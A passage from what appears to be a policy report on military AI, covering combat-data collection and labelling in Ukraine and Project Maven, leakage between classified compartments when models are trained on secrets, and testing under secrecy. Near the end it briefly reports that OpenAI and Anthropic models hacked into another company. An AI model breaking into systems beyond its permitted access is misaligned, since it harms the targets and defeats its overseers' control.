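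Someone then has to move the recordings to where developers can use them. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and the Navy keeps very little of it (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*). Over a satellite link of 100 megabits a second, one ship would need 139 days to send one day's data. The crew can carry disks ashore, process the data on board or throw most of it away.

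Next, people select the useful parts and label them, typically by drawing a box around each vehicle and choosing its type from a list. Labelling sonar or radar data takes a trained specialist. During training, the model predicts what is in each image, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. This process repeats over the whole collection, usually many times.

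Developers test the model on held-out data, which they have kept out of training, but this is easy to get wrong. In the 1990s DARPA and the US Air Force made MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles that researchers used for decades. The collectors had kept each vehicle in its own spot for both the training and test images. In 2004 the German researchers Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that a program could often identify a vehicle by the ground around it. A high score on MSTAR was therefore weak evidence that a model recognised the vehicles themselves.

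A model that passes may still have to be shrunk to run on a drone's small chip, which can make it less accurate. Once the model is in use, its mistakes become the most valuable new data, provided somebody reports them. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting display, lets users confirm or reject the labels its recognition models suggest, according to CSIS. In Ukraine, an April 2026 government resolution lets the defence ministry buy new products to test in combat. Units that test them write a report and can attach video, log files and intercepted radio traffic.

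### Two million hours of video

Suppose an army has two million hours of drone video and takes one frame from every second, which gives 7.2 billion frames. If one frame in 10,000 shows a rare vehicle, there are 720,000 useful frames. An analyst who needs five seconds to label each one would finish in 1,000 hours, about half a working year. But somebody has to find those frames first, and looking at every frame for one second would take two million hours, or 1,000 people working for a year.

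Many of those frames are also nearly identical. If a drone typically keeps the vehicle in view for a minute, 720,000 frames come from only 12,000 sightings, and the 60 frames of one sighting show the same vehicle in the same light against the same trees. Statisticians use a standard formula to estimate how many independent observations such a collection is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

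Here n is the number of frames, m is the number in each sighting, and r is how closely frames from one sighting resemble each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With r at 0.9, the 720,000 frames are equivalent to about 13,300 independent ones. Strictly speaking, the formula applies to estimating an average, such as an error rate, so it is only a rough guide to how much a model can learn. Neighbouring frames are more useful for a model that has to follow a moving target, because it needs to learn the movement.

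Because of this repetition, the army can take one frame every ten seconds and still catch most sightings, which leaves only 720 million frames to search. It can then run a rough model on those frames before analysts look at them. Suppose that this model flags 80 percent of the frames that show the vehicle and, by mistake, 1 percent of the others. Analysts would have about 7.3 million flagged frames to check. At one second each, that would take about 2,000 hours, or one working year instead of 1,000.

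The rough model misses a fifth of the frames that contain the vehicle. These probably include most of the vehicles in fog, under nets or half behind a barn, so a new model trained on the flagged frames learns mainly from easy cases. Checking some of the rejected frames at random helps very little because the vehicle is so rare that analysts would expect to find about two in 100,000 of them.

Repetition can also inflate test scores. If developers split frames between training and testing at random, nearly every test frame has an almost identical neighbour in the training set, and the model can score well by remembering it. They should instead reserve whole flights for testing, and preferably whole regions and seasons.

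### Ukraine opens its archives

The two million hours in the example match the real archive of OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system. OCHI began in 2022 by showing commanders the video from all nearby drones on one screen. Its team then started saving the footage as a record of the war. By December 2024 it had collected two million hours from more than 15,000 drone crews and was adding five or six terabytes a day, its founder Oleksandr Dmitriev told Reuters.

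The defence ministry's labelled collection is much smaller. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). OCHI's archive, sampled at one frame a second, would yield more than a thousand times as many. At five seconds a frame, people could have labelled the ministry's collection in about 7,000 hours. The ability to find good examples and recognise what they showed was probably scarcer than labelling time.

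A separate platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, runs on Palantir software. Its first data were ordinary and thermal images of drones in flight, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the platform's first purpose as helping companies build interceptors that find and destroy such drones without a pilot. By June 2026, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access.

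A cabinet resolution of 12 March 2026 set the terms for training on the ministry's data. The law firm Asters summarises them in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. A company applies to the ministry, which has 30 days to check the company's ownership, sanctions record and any links to Russia. Successful applicants receive a non-exclusive licence, which is free for Ukrainian firms. Foreign defence ministries can get access by agreement. Nobody may extract, copy or transfer the footage itself.

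Developers instead send their training code to the platform, which runs it on the data, according to Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI*. This protects the footage, but developers who cannot browse it will probably find it harder to spot wrong labels or work out why a model keeps failing.

Steckler and Winter-Levy see the ban on copying as a way to keep allies involved. Partners who train on Ukraine's platform have to keep returning for new data, and Ukraine can withdraw permission. If it handed over its archive, it would have nothing left to trade. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukraine is the first country in the world* that in return it expects faster progress on autonomous systems for the front.

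Germany announced a data partnership with Ukraine in April. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August and became the first foreign partner admitted to Avengers Labs (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

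Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect troops who are still fighting, as Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The delay makes the data less useful, because drones and the defences against them can change within weeks. Continuous updates are still an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which Ukraine gave a single supplier access to historical data, according to Resilience Media.

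Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that a detection system trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no false alarm rate and does not explain how it determined the total number of targets, which presumably includes only those that a person or another sensor eventually found. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from the ministry, reports that one developer has automated 95 percent of the drone interception process. That figure measures how much of the pilot's work has been automated, not how often the interceptor hits its target.

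CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that attack drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time under manual control, and 70 to 80 percent when software steers the last stretch. Jamming is the main reason for the difference, since a drone that steers itself no longer needs the radio link. Measuring how much the combat footage contributed would require training the same software with and without the footage and flying both versions.

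### Project Maven in the snow

Project Maven faced the labelling problem from its start in 2017. Its team began with about 150,000 images labelled by hand. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had also paid online gig workers, who probably did not know what the work was for, to label images for the project.

That December the team took its first product to the Middle East to find people, vehicles and buildings in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Defense One reported at the time that the software began at about 60 percent accuracy and reached about 80 percent after a week and a handful of updates. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats the 80 percent figure. This is an early example of how quickly a model can improve when developers are close enough to the field to fix the errors that appear there.

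Some special operations troops, however, disconnected the software because they found it useless, according to Lawfare's review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

The two accounts may both be right. Suppose a day's video contains 10,000 objects, 100 of which are vehicles. A model that finds 80 percent of the vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of the other objects for vehicles raises 80 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Its developers can truthfully report that it finds 80 percent of vehicles, while its users notice that 55 percent of its alerts are wrong. If half the objects were vehicles, 99 percent of the same model's alerts would be right.

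Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, with Maven's figure falling to 30 percent in snow, according to a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024 and summarised in the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. The summary doesn't include a figure for soldiers in snow, so the size of the gap in those conditions is unknown.

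The drop in accuracy in snow is a clear case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Much of Maven's early footage came from the Middle East. A model trained on that footage may recognise a tank partly by dark tracks in pale sand, hard shadows or engine heat. Snow changes all of these, so the same tank produces pixels unlike any in the training data.

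A model's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracy in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs:

overall accuracy = sum over all conditions of (share of images × accuracy in that condition)

A hypothetical model classifies 66 percent of images correctly on bare ground and 30 percent in snow. On a test set in which one image in six shows snow, it scores 60 percent. In a winter campaign where two images in three show snow, the same model scores 42 percent. An army that knows the model's accuracy in both conditions can predict this drop, but it can't predict the effect of a condition missing from the test set, such as a new kind of camouflage.

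Retraining on winter footage would probably restore much of the lost performance, but someone has to record and label that footage first. The enemy causes other shifts deliberately. In 2024 Russian crews began fitting tanks with large metal sheds to protect them from drones, which hid the tanks' usual outline. Manson told The Wire China that the Pentagon has also moved Maven from the deserts where it began to the South China Sea. The targets there are ships, and the background is waves.

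The 2024 accuracy figures are for models the Pentagon has since replaced. Later public figures mostly measure speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven Smart System matched the output of a targeting unit that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS also quotes an unnamed official who credits recognition models with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with another fivefold. These figures don't measure how often the yellow box on the screen surrounds the wrong thing. That error rate matters more when targeting is faster, because people have less time to check each box.

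The Pentagon still pays people to label data. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years to support Maven's models. If an hour of labelling costs $50 (an invented rate), the full amount would pay for about two million hours a year, enough to look at every frame in the invented archive once a year. The richest military customer can therefore afford to have people label data on this scale, though the work is still slow.

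### Evidence from Chinese police contracts

The best causal evidence that government data helps AI companies grow comes from a study of Chinese policing, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. Chinese police forces hire private companies to recognise faces in street-camera video, and these companies often train their software on the video.

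Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared police contracts with one another. Comparing companies that won contracts with those that lost would mislead, because police may choose the best companies, and a contract also brings money and prestige. They called a contract data-rich if the local police had many surveillance cameras relative to the population, and data-scarce if they had few. Both kinds of contract brought money and a government customer, but only data-rich contracts brought a lot of video. The study then counted the software products each company registered before and after its contract, separating products for government from those for commercial customers such as shops and banks.

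Over about three years, winners of data-rich contracts registered a few more commercial software products per company than winners of data-scarce ones, which is a large difference for firms of this kind. The data-rich winners also produced more software for storing and moving large amounts of data, as one would expect if they had suddenly acquired a lot of it. The study found that richer regions, larger contracts and better reputations did not account for the gap.

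The study counts products and does not measure how good or profitable they were. It also leaves out the harm to the people whose faces the police recorded without asking.

Applying it to defence is harder. A model trained on faces in police video can also serve a bank, because faces look much the same at the bank's entrance, but a model that recognises submarine engines has no civilian customer. Military secrecy also often prevents contractors from reusing what they have learned, which police contractors could do fairly freely. The effect should be strongest where a military task closely resembles a civilian one, such as navigating without satellite signals, inspecting equipment or spotting small drones near an airport.

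The British pilot projects with Ukraine may provide a test. Janes reported that one uses Ukrainian data to turn fibre-optic cables into sensors. The first product is due to guard a British defence site against "protestors and hostile actors", and officials expect later versions to protect airports, prisons and railways. Those later uses would be a spillover of the kind Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman measured. A system developed with battlefield data would also be used on civilians exercising their legal right to protest.

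### Why so much data stays unused

Many military sensors store data in their own format because their makers never expected anyone to combine it with data from other sensors. Before Maven Smart System, analysts sometimes compared printouts from separate terminals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that his colleagues had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024, US Central Command's version of the system drew on 179 data sources. Connecting these sources helped analysts immediately, but developers who want training data still need labels, and most old recordings have none.

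Classification and ownership disputes both keep some data from developers who could use it. Suppose the Pentagon lends a contractor 10,000 hours of video, and the contractor labels it and trains a model. The Pentagon owns the video, but the contractor may own the labels, training code and model weights unless the contract covers them. If it does own them and the model later fails in snow, the Pentagon has to pay the same company to retrain it or pay a competitor to label the video again.

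The Pentagon has had this problem with aircraft. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 GAO report which found that the Army and Air Force lacked the technical data rights they needed to maintain equipment such as the C-17 transport and the F-22 fighter as they wished. In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes, to help its buyers obtain the rights to change and upgrade a system with or without the original supplier. Suppliers have reason to resist, because a start-up whose main asset is a carefully labelled dataset would be making it possible for the Pentagon to replace the start-up.

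The January 2026 memorandum addressed offices' reluctance to share data. It gave every part of the Pentagon 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data at every classification level, including which systems hold it and how to access it. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, may order the release of any department data to a cleared user with a valid purpose, within security rules. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who can overrule it or take the matter to the deputy secretary.

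These orders improve the incentives, because refusing to share data now takes more work. But according to the memorandum, the Pentagon had required the catalogues since May 2021, so many offices had apparently gone nearly five years without completing them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many offices met the new deadline, or how many refusals CDAO has overturned. Nine months after the order, Feinberg complained that faulty classification was trapping data.

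With full compliance, a developer could use a catalogue to find out that an office holds 40,000 hours of infrared video and whom to ask for it, but somebody would still have to convert and label the files. Compliance also wouldn't recover data that a crew deleted because the ship's disks were full.

### Simulation and commercial images

Because real recordings are hard to obtain, developers might simulate them instead. A simulator can place a digital model of a rare launcher in snow, fog or a burning village and produce thousands of images, each with a perfect label because the software sets the launcher's position. The memorandum supports this approach with Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation.

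*RarePlanes* (2021), by Jacob Shermeyer and colleagues, is the best-known test of artificial overhead images as training data. It combined 253 real satellite scenes, in which people had marked 14,700 aircraft, with 50,000 artificial images containing about 630,000. On real images, models trained only on artificial ones did clearly worse than models trained on all the real data. Models trained on artificial images and then on roughly a tenth of the real ones came close. Simulation can replace a lot of labelling, but some real examples remain necessary. Parked aircraft are also an easy subject, and a simulator can't show new methods of concealment that its programmers don't know about.

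Peter Kant, who runs Enabled Intelligence, argues that real footage contains weather, terrain and surprises that no simulation can reproduce. He has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells such footage. In June 2026 the company began offering labelled data from more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video to approved users in Ukraine, and in the United States and other NATO countries, as DefenseScoop reported in *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*. Those hours equal about a quarter of OCHI's total at the end of 2024. Companies can therefore now buy combat data, at least in the form of drone video, despite the common claim that they cannot. Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, so buyers cannot easily judge what is missing from it.

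Commercial satellite images are another substitute. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. These images work well for counting aircraft on a runway or ships in a port. They are much less useful for a low-flying drone that has to recognise a moving vehicle from the side, and they contain no sound or radio signals.

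Steckler and Winter-Levy add that combat data loses value as the fighting changes, and that data from different wars is not always interchangeable. American and Israeli recordings come largely from overhead surveillance of weaker opponents, while Ukraine's show two large armies using drones across the battlefield. Data from the two decades of operations that the January memorandum praises may therefore be a poor guide to a war with China. The US Navy also has no recordings of a major naval battle to train models on, because it has not fought one since 1945.

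### What general-purpose models would gain

The two million hours of video that OCHI had collected by late 2024 is a lot for training a model to find tanks, but little for training a general-purpose model. YouTube's users upload more than 500 hours a minute, so they add that much in under three days. Most of the combat footage also shows similar fields from a similar height. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in March 2026 that Google's models have an advantage in robotics because of YouTube and the company's home cameras.

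Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that language models were trained on little combat data, although military staffs now use them to rank targets and support decisions. Drone video would do little to fix that. A language model that helps plan operations would learn more from orders, intelligence reports, supply records and reviews of what went wrong, especially if they recorded what the commander knew and decided at the time, and what happened next. Armed forces have written such documents for decades but keep many of the most useful ones secret.

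## Running and training models on classified networks

A language model can process classified material without being trained on it. For example, an analyst can give it a classified report, ask for a summary and close the session. Until 2026 the Pentagon used commercial language models on classified networks in roughly this way. It now also plans to train them on classified data, which is harder to undo if something goes wrong.

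### How a model gets onto a classified network

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of weights, the numbers set during training. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. The supplier provides the weights and the software that runs them, security staff check the files, and engineers copy them onto approved computers inside the network. The copy has no connection to the supplier's systems and cannot search the public web. It stays the same when the supplier releases a better model.

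AI developers often rely on other companies to host their models. Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir provided the software platform and Amazon Web Services (AWS) the cloud computing, according to Erik German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026). The Pentagon grades such clouds by "Impact Level". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains that Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information and Level 6 is for secret information. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

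On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. The companies are SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The official release, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives neither dates nor prices. A spokesperson said that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

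Suppliers see little of how their models are used on classified networks, because the questions, answers and logs stay inside. With an ordinary commercial service, a company can look for misuse and study wrong answers. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had been used in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

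The OpenAI engineers who work inside military units may see more, but they cannot show classified examples to colleagues without clearances, so the people who could fix a fault may get only a vague description of it. OpenAI's amended agreement has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain what the company is allowed to check, but the government redacted all of it. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) questioned the classified agreements, including how little the Pentagon had told Congress and the public about its use of the tools.

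### Reading, retrieving and learning

The simplest way to use a model with classified material is to paste a document into the prompt. The model uses the text to answer, but its weights do not change, so it retains nothing if the system deletes the session afterwards. The text could still remain in an overlooked log or temporary copy, so the whole system has to run on a network approved for the document.

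Pasting text into the prompt is impractical when the answer could be in any of 50,000 reports. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first indexes the reports by meaning and keyword. When an analyst asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches the reports that analyst is allowed to see and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The model then uses them to write an answer. An analyst who works on Iraq gets nothing about secret sources in China, because the software doesn't search those files.

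Several companies sell parts of this arrangement. Unstructured converts messy files into a searchable form, Arize AI checks the results for errors, and Ask Sage provides the user interface. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage but had left by then, told German that the market was probably worth $2 billion a year, though this is still an insider's guess.

Training changes a model's weights, and every later answer depends on all of those weights. A filing system can block access to a report for someone without the right clearance, but weights don't store reports separately, so access to each one can't be blocked. The model's answers also carry no record of which documents shaped them. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond's company profits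 from the alternative to training on secrets, but he is right that such training undermines compartmentalization.

The risk of revealing information about training data is much smaller for recognition models than for language models, which users can ask anything. The Pentagon has trained recognition models on its own drone footage for years, and a program that can only draw a box around an object and label it "tank" has few ways to reveal where the footage came from.

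### One model, two compartments

Suppose a navy has two compartments of secret information about the same foreign port. The first contains reports from an agent who works in the shipyard, and 200 people may read them. The second contains recordings from a hidden underwater sensor, and 300 people may use them. Fifty people have access to both, so 450 have access to at least one. The navy trains one model on both compartments and gives it to all 450.

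A sonar analyst with no access to the shipyard reports asks a model when a new submarine will go to sea, and learns that it will sail on the 14th because a faulty pump has delayed it. The answer contains no secret document and no agent's name, but only someone inside the shipyard could have known about the pump, so the analyst now knows that the navy has an agent there.

The model may also combine facts that nobody had put together. If the agent reported when a submarine left and the recordings show when the sensor first detected it, the model can estimate the sensor's range, which may be more secret than either fact. According to a blog at Canisius University, older military software also drew inferences, but from a limited number of rules that people had written and could check. Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might infer.

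How often would this happen? There are 250 people who may use the sensor recordings but not the shipyard reports. If each asks ten questions about the port a week for 50 weeks, the model gives them 125,000 answers a year. If one answer in 10,000 reveals something from the shipyard, there are about 12 leaks a year, and an enemy may need only one to find the agent. (The rates are invented. A real one would depend on the training, and on whether anyone was trying to extract secrets.)

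The navy could check answers before users see them. A filter that catches 90 percent of leaks would still miss an average of 1.25 a year, which gives about a 71 percent chance of at least one leak in a year. If it also wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless answers, analysts lose about 1,250 answers a year. The filter needs information about the shipyard secrets to detect them, so they could leak from the filter itself. It will also detect a name more easily than a revealing remark about a pump.

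Training separate models removes this kind of leak, provided each person gets only the model that matches their access. The navy needs three models: one for people in the first compartment, one for the second and one for both. With ten compartments, there are up to 1,023 combinations. If computing and testing cost an invented $100,000 per model, three models cost $300,000 and 1,023 cost about $102 million, and the navy pays again whenever it moves to a newer base model. Few organisations would need every combination. Developers can also save computing by training a small set of extra weights for each compartment and loading only the sets a user is cleared for, but they would still have to test how the sets behave together.

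Retrieval is the cheapest solution for most factual questions, and it makes mistakes easier to correct. If the agent comes under suspicion and the navy wants to withdraw the reports, it can delete them from the store. It cannot simply delete them from a model trained on them. Methods exist for making models forget, but the material often comes back after further training. The safe course is to return to a copy saved before the training and retrain it without the reports.

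Retrieval also has drawbacks. The search may miss the crucial report, and a model that reads 30 passages at a time won't detect a pattern spread over 50,000. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." But with too little information, the model can't do the job.

Access controls also depend on documents being marked correctly, and Pentagon leaders consider the markings unreliable. The pilot programme that Lawrence described in October would use AI to help manage classification. This might correct many old mistakes, but if the software marks a document too low, a retrieval system will quickly give it to people who should not have it.

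A sensible compromise is to train a shared model only on material that all its users may see, and to supply compartmented material through retrieval. The navy's model could then learn the vocabulary of submarine hunting and the format of an intelligence report without learning about the agent.

### The Pentagon's training plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Under the proposal, as summarised in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The data could include surveillance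 reports and battlefield assessments. Earlier training contracts had covered older computer vision models and commercially available data.

A model trained on classified data could use information about events the public has never heard of to recognise when something similar is happening. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thought the main danger lay within the department. The public would never use these versions, but if the whole Pentagon shared one model, staff could get information above their clearance. The navy has the same problem with 450 users, but a model shared across the Pentagon could have up to three million.

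Before training models on classified data, the Pentagon intended to measure how well they performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. This is a good way to test whether the training helps, but a less informative test for leaks, because the images contain nothing that only some users are allowed to know. Developers could better test for leaks by planting invented facts in the data, treating them as secret, and asking testers to extract them from the finished model.

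Owning the training data does not determine who owns the trained weights, but the supplier is unlikely to be able to remove them from the classified network because they would probably be as secret as the data. The military version would also fall behind whenever the supplier released a better model, and the Pentagon would have to repeat the training on the new model or keep using the old one.

There is no public sign that training on classified data has begun. The May 2026 agreements are about deploying models, and the announcement does not mention training. The agreements may still make such training easier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, stressed that the new suppliers include open-source ones, and the Pentagon could have its own cleared staff train a model whose weights are freely available. The lack of public information is only weak evidence that training has not begun,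 because the government redacted much of the companies' amended contracts.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Israel appears to have trained a language model on secret data. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence branch, had built one from intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages, many of them Palestinian. Work sped up after the Gaza war began in October 2023, with help from reservists who had worked at large technology companies. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had been deployed.

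Unit 8200 had a better reason to train a model than the Pentagon often has. Commercial models had learned mostly formal written Arabic, but people speak dialect on the phone, and the internet contains few transcripts of private calls. Retrieval can supply missing facts but can't easily teach a model a dialect. Leakage between users may also matter less in one intelligence unit than across a department of three million people, if everyone who uses the model is cleared for the intercepts.

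The people whose calls trained the model face different risks. Most were presumably of no intelligence interest, yet the model might repeat parts of their conversations. It may also misread a joke or an idiom, and an analyst who trusts it could then treat an innocent person as a suspect. The Pentagon's plan would raise the same concerns if its surveillance reports include bystanders' words.

### Approved computing is scarce

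Running and training models on classified networks requires powerful chips in buildings that meet the rules for secret work. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported in July that CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest developers, would install its platform in SCIFs, the sealed facilities where agencies keep classified intelligence. Its partner Leidos, a defence contractor, would handle accreditation and security. CoreWeave can already get chips but lacks permission to run them alongside classified data, which Leidos has long experience of obtaining.

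A month earlier, AWS had opened a Secret-level cloud where contractors could run their own classified work, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). AWS also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits for its services, a maximum like a contract ceiling. Credits lower the cost of starting with AWS more than the cost of leaving.

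Isolation also leaves chips idle more of the time. Suppose a classified network needs 1,000 chips at its busiest hour but only 300 on average. A commercial cloud could rent the idle chips to other customers, but the classified network cannot easily do so. A second network at another classification level needs its own spare chips.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was working in 2026 on an "AI arsenal" to secure enough capacity for frontier models. He told an intelligence conference that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go", according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026). The $46 billion request for government-owned computing was meant to ease this shortage, but Congress is unlikely to approve it.

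### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 ordered CDAO to arrange with suppliers for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". It also told the Department of War to make this a primary criterion when choosing future models. The rule favours companies that already have cleared engineers and an approved host, because a newcomer could easily spend the 30 days on paperwork.

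Suppose a supplier releases a new version every 60 days. If each one takes 30 days to reach the classified network, users there have the latest version half the time and are one version behind the other half. If approval takes 90 days, they are always one or two versions behind. Meeting the target leaves very little time to test each version.

The record on unclassified networks suggests that 30 days is ambitious. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other models would soon follow. In June, OpenAI expected to join in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). xAI's Grok joined the same day, and both were approved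 only up to Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A first approval should take longer than an update, so the delay does not prove that CDAO is breaking the rule.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how quickly new model versions reach its classified networks. CDAO has become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts urged the renamed office to share as much with the public as CDAO used to.

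### Better tools at home

In September one unnamed US official estimated that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, work inside an email inbox or let the official build agents, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official did not blame the models for the difference, and a newer model would fix none of these problems, so the 30-day rule addresses only part of the gap.

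A defence official rated two older Pentagon tools, Ask Sage and the Army's CamoGPT, above the early GenAI.mil for security and range of uses, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, published by the special operations association SOAA. CamoGPT also works on the military's Secret network. In April 2026 GenAI.mil handled only unclassified work and could not search secure outside databases. A Pentagon official said the department wanted AI tools at "all classification levels" but would not give a timetable.

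Even so, more than two million people used GenAI.mil in a single week, according to a September report (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About three million people are eligible, so that is remarkable for a service less than a year old. But it is a poor measure of the service's usefulness, because Hegseth had told everyone in the department to log in, and another unnamed official refused to see any staff member whose work had not been through AI at least once.

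## Testing and assurance when the work is secret

Few of the two million people who used GenAI.mil in one week could tell how often it was wrong, although they could tell whether it saved them time. Measuring the error rate is part of assurance, which means evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Assurance requires a stated use, tests that represent that use, independent evaluators, reports of failures, and retesting after significant changes. Secrecy makes most of these harder to achieve, though it can improve the tests themselves.

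### What secrecy does to each requirement

An army testing a model that finds air-defence launchers in drone video needs a more specific claim than "it finds launchers", such as "by day, from below 3,000 metres, it finds 90 percent of launchers and raises at most one false alarm an hour". Someone cleared to read the plans for the operation can write a very exact claim. The supplier often can't, because it sees little of what happens on classified networks. It may test a general-purpose model thoroughly for office work while the customer uses it to rank targets.

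Secrecy helps most by making tests more realistic. Only people with clearances can test a model on recordings of a hostile radar or footage of a captured launcher. Some signals are too sensitive to transmit on an open range, where foreign satellites might pick them up. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists security as one reason for doing more testing in simulators.

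Secret tests stay out of training data. Language models are trained on public text, which often includes published test questions, so a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the answers. Classified questions avoid this problem as long as nobody trains a model on them.

Outsiders cannot repeat a secret test. Outside researchers used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images, to show that a program could identify vehicles by the ground around them. If the collection had been secret, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

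Secrecy also reduces the number of people who look for flaws. If each reviewer has a 5 percent chance of spotting a particular flaw, five reviewers working separately have a 23 percent chance of finding it, and 100 have a 99 percent chance. The real gap may be larger, since people with clearances often have similar training and employers and so tend to miss the same things.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners who favour open models partly because outsiders can examine them. It cites the US cybersecurity agency's view that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get hold of the tools anyway. This argument is weaker for the launcher detector. Thousands of organisations can use and repair a published security tool, but only one army and its allies use the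 detector, and the enemy would gain most from studying it. With a copy of the model, enemy engineers could try camouflage patterns on a computer until one worked. If the model runs on drones, secrecy only delays this, because some drones will crash on the enemy's side of the front.

Airlines learn from each other's accidents because investigators publish their reports. A military unit may classify a report on a similar failure because it reveals where the system is weak, so other units, allies and the supplier's engineers may never hear of the failure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents involving its own models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Other developers could then check their own models for the same behaviour,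 whereas perhaps only a few officials would have known if the incidents had happened on a classified network.

A model on an isolated classified network stays the same until someone replaces it, so earlier test results remain valid, whereas a commercial service can change at any time. But the Pentagon wants new models on these networks within 30 days of their public release, which gives testers little time.

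### How many trials it takes

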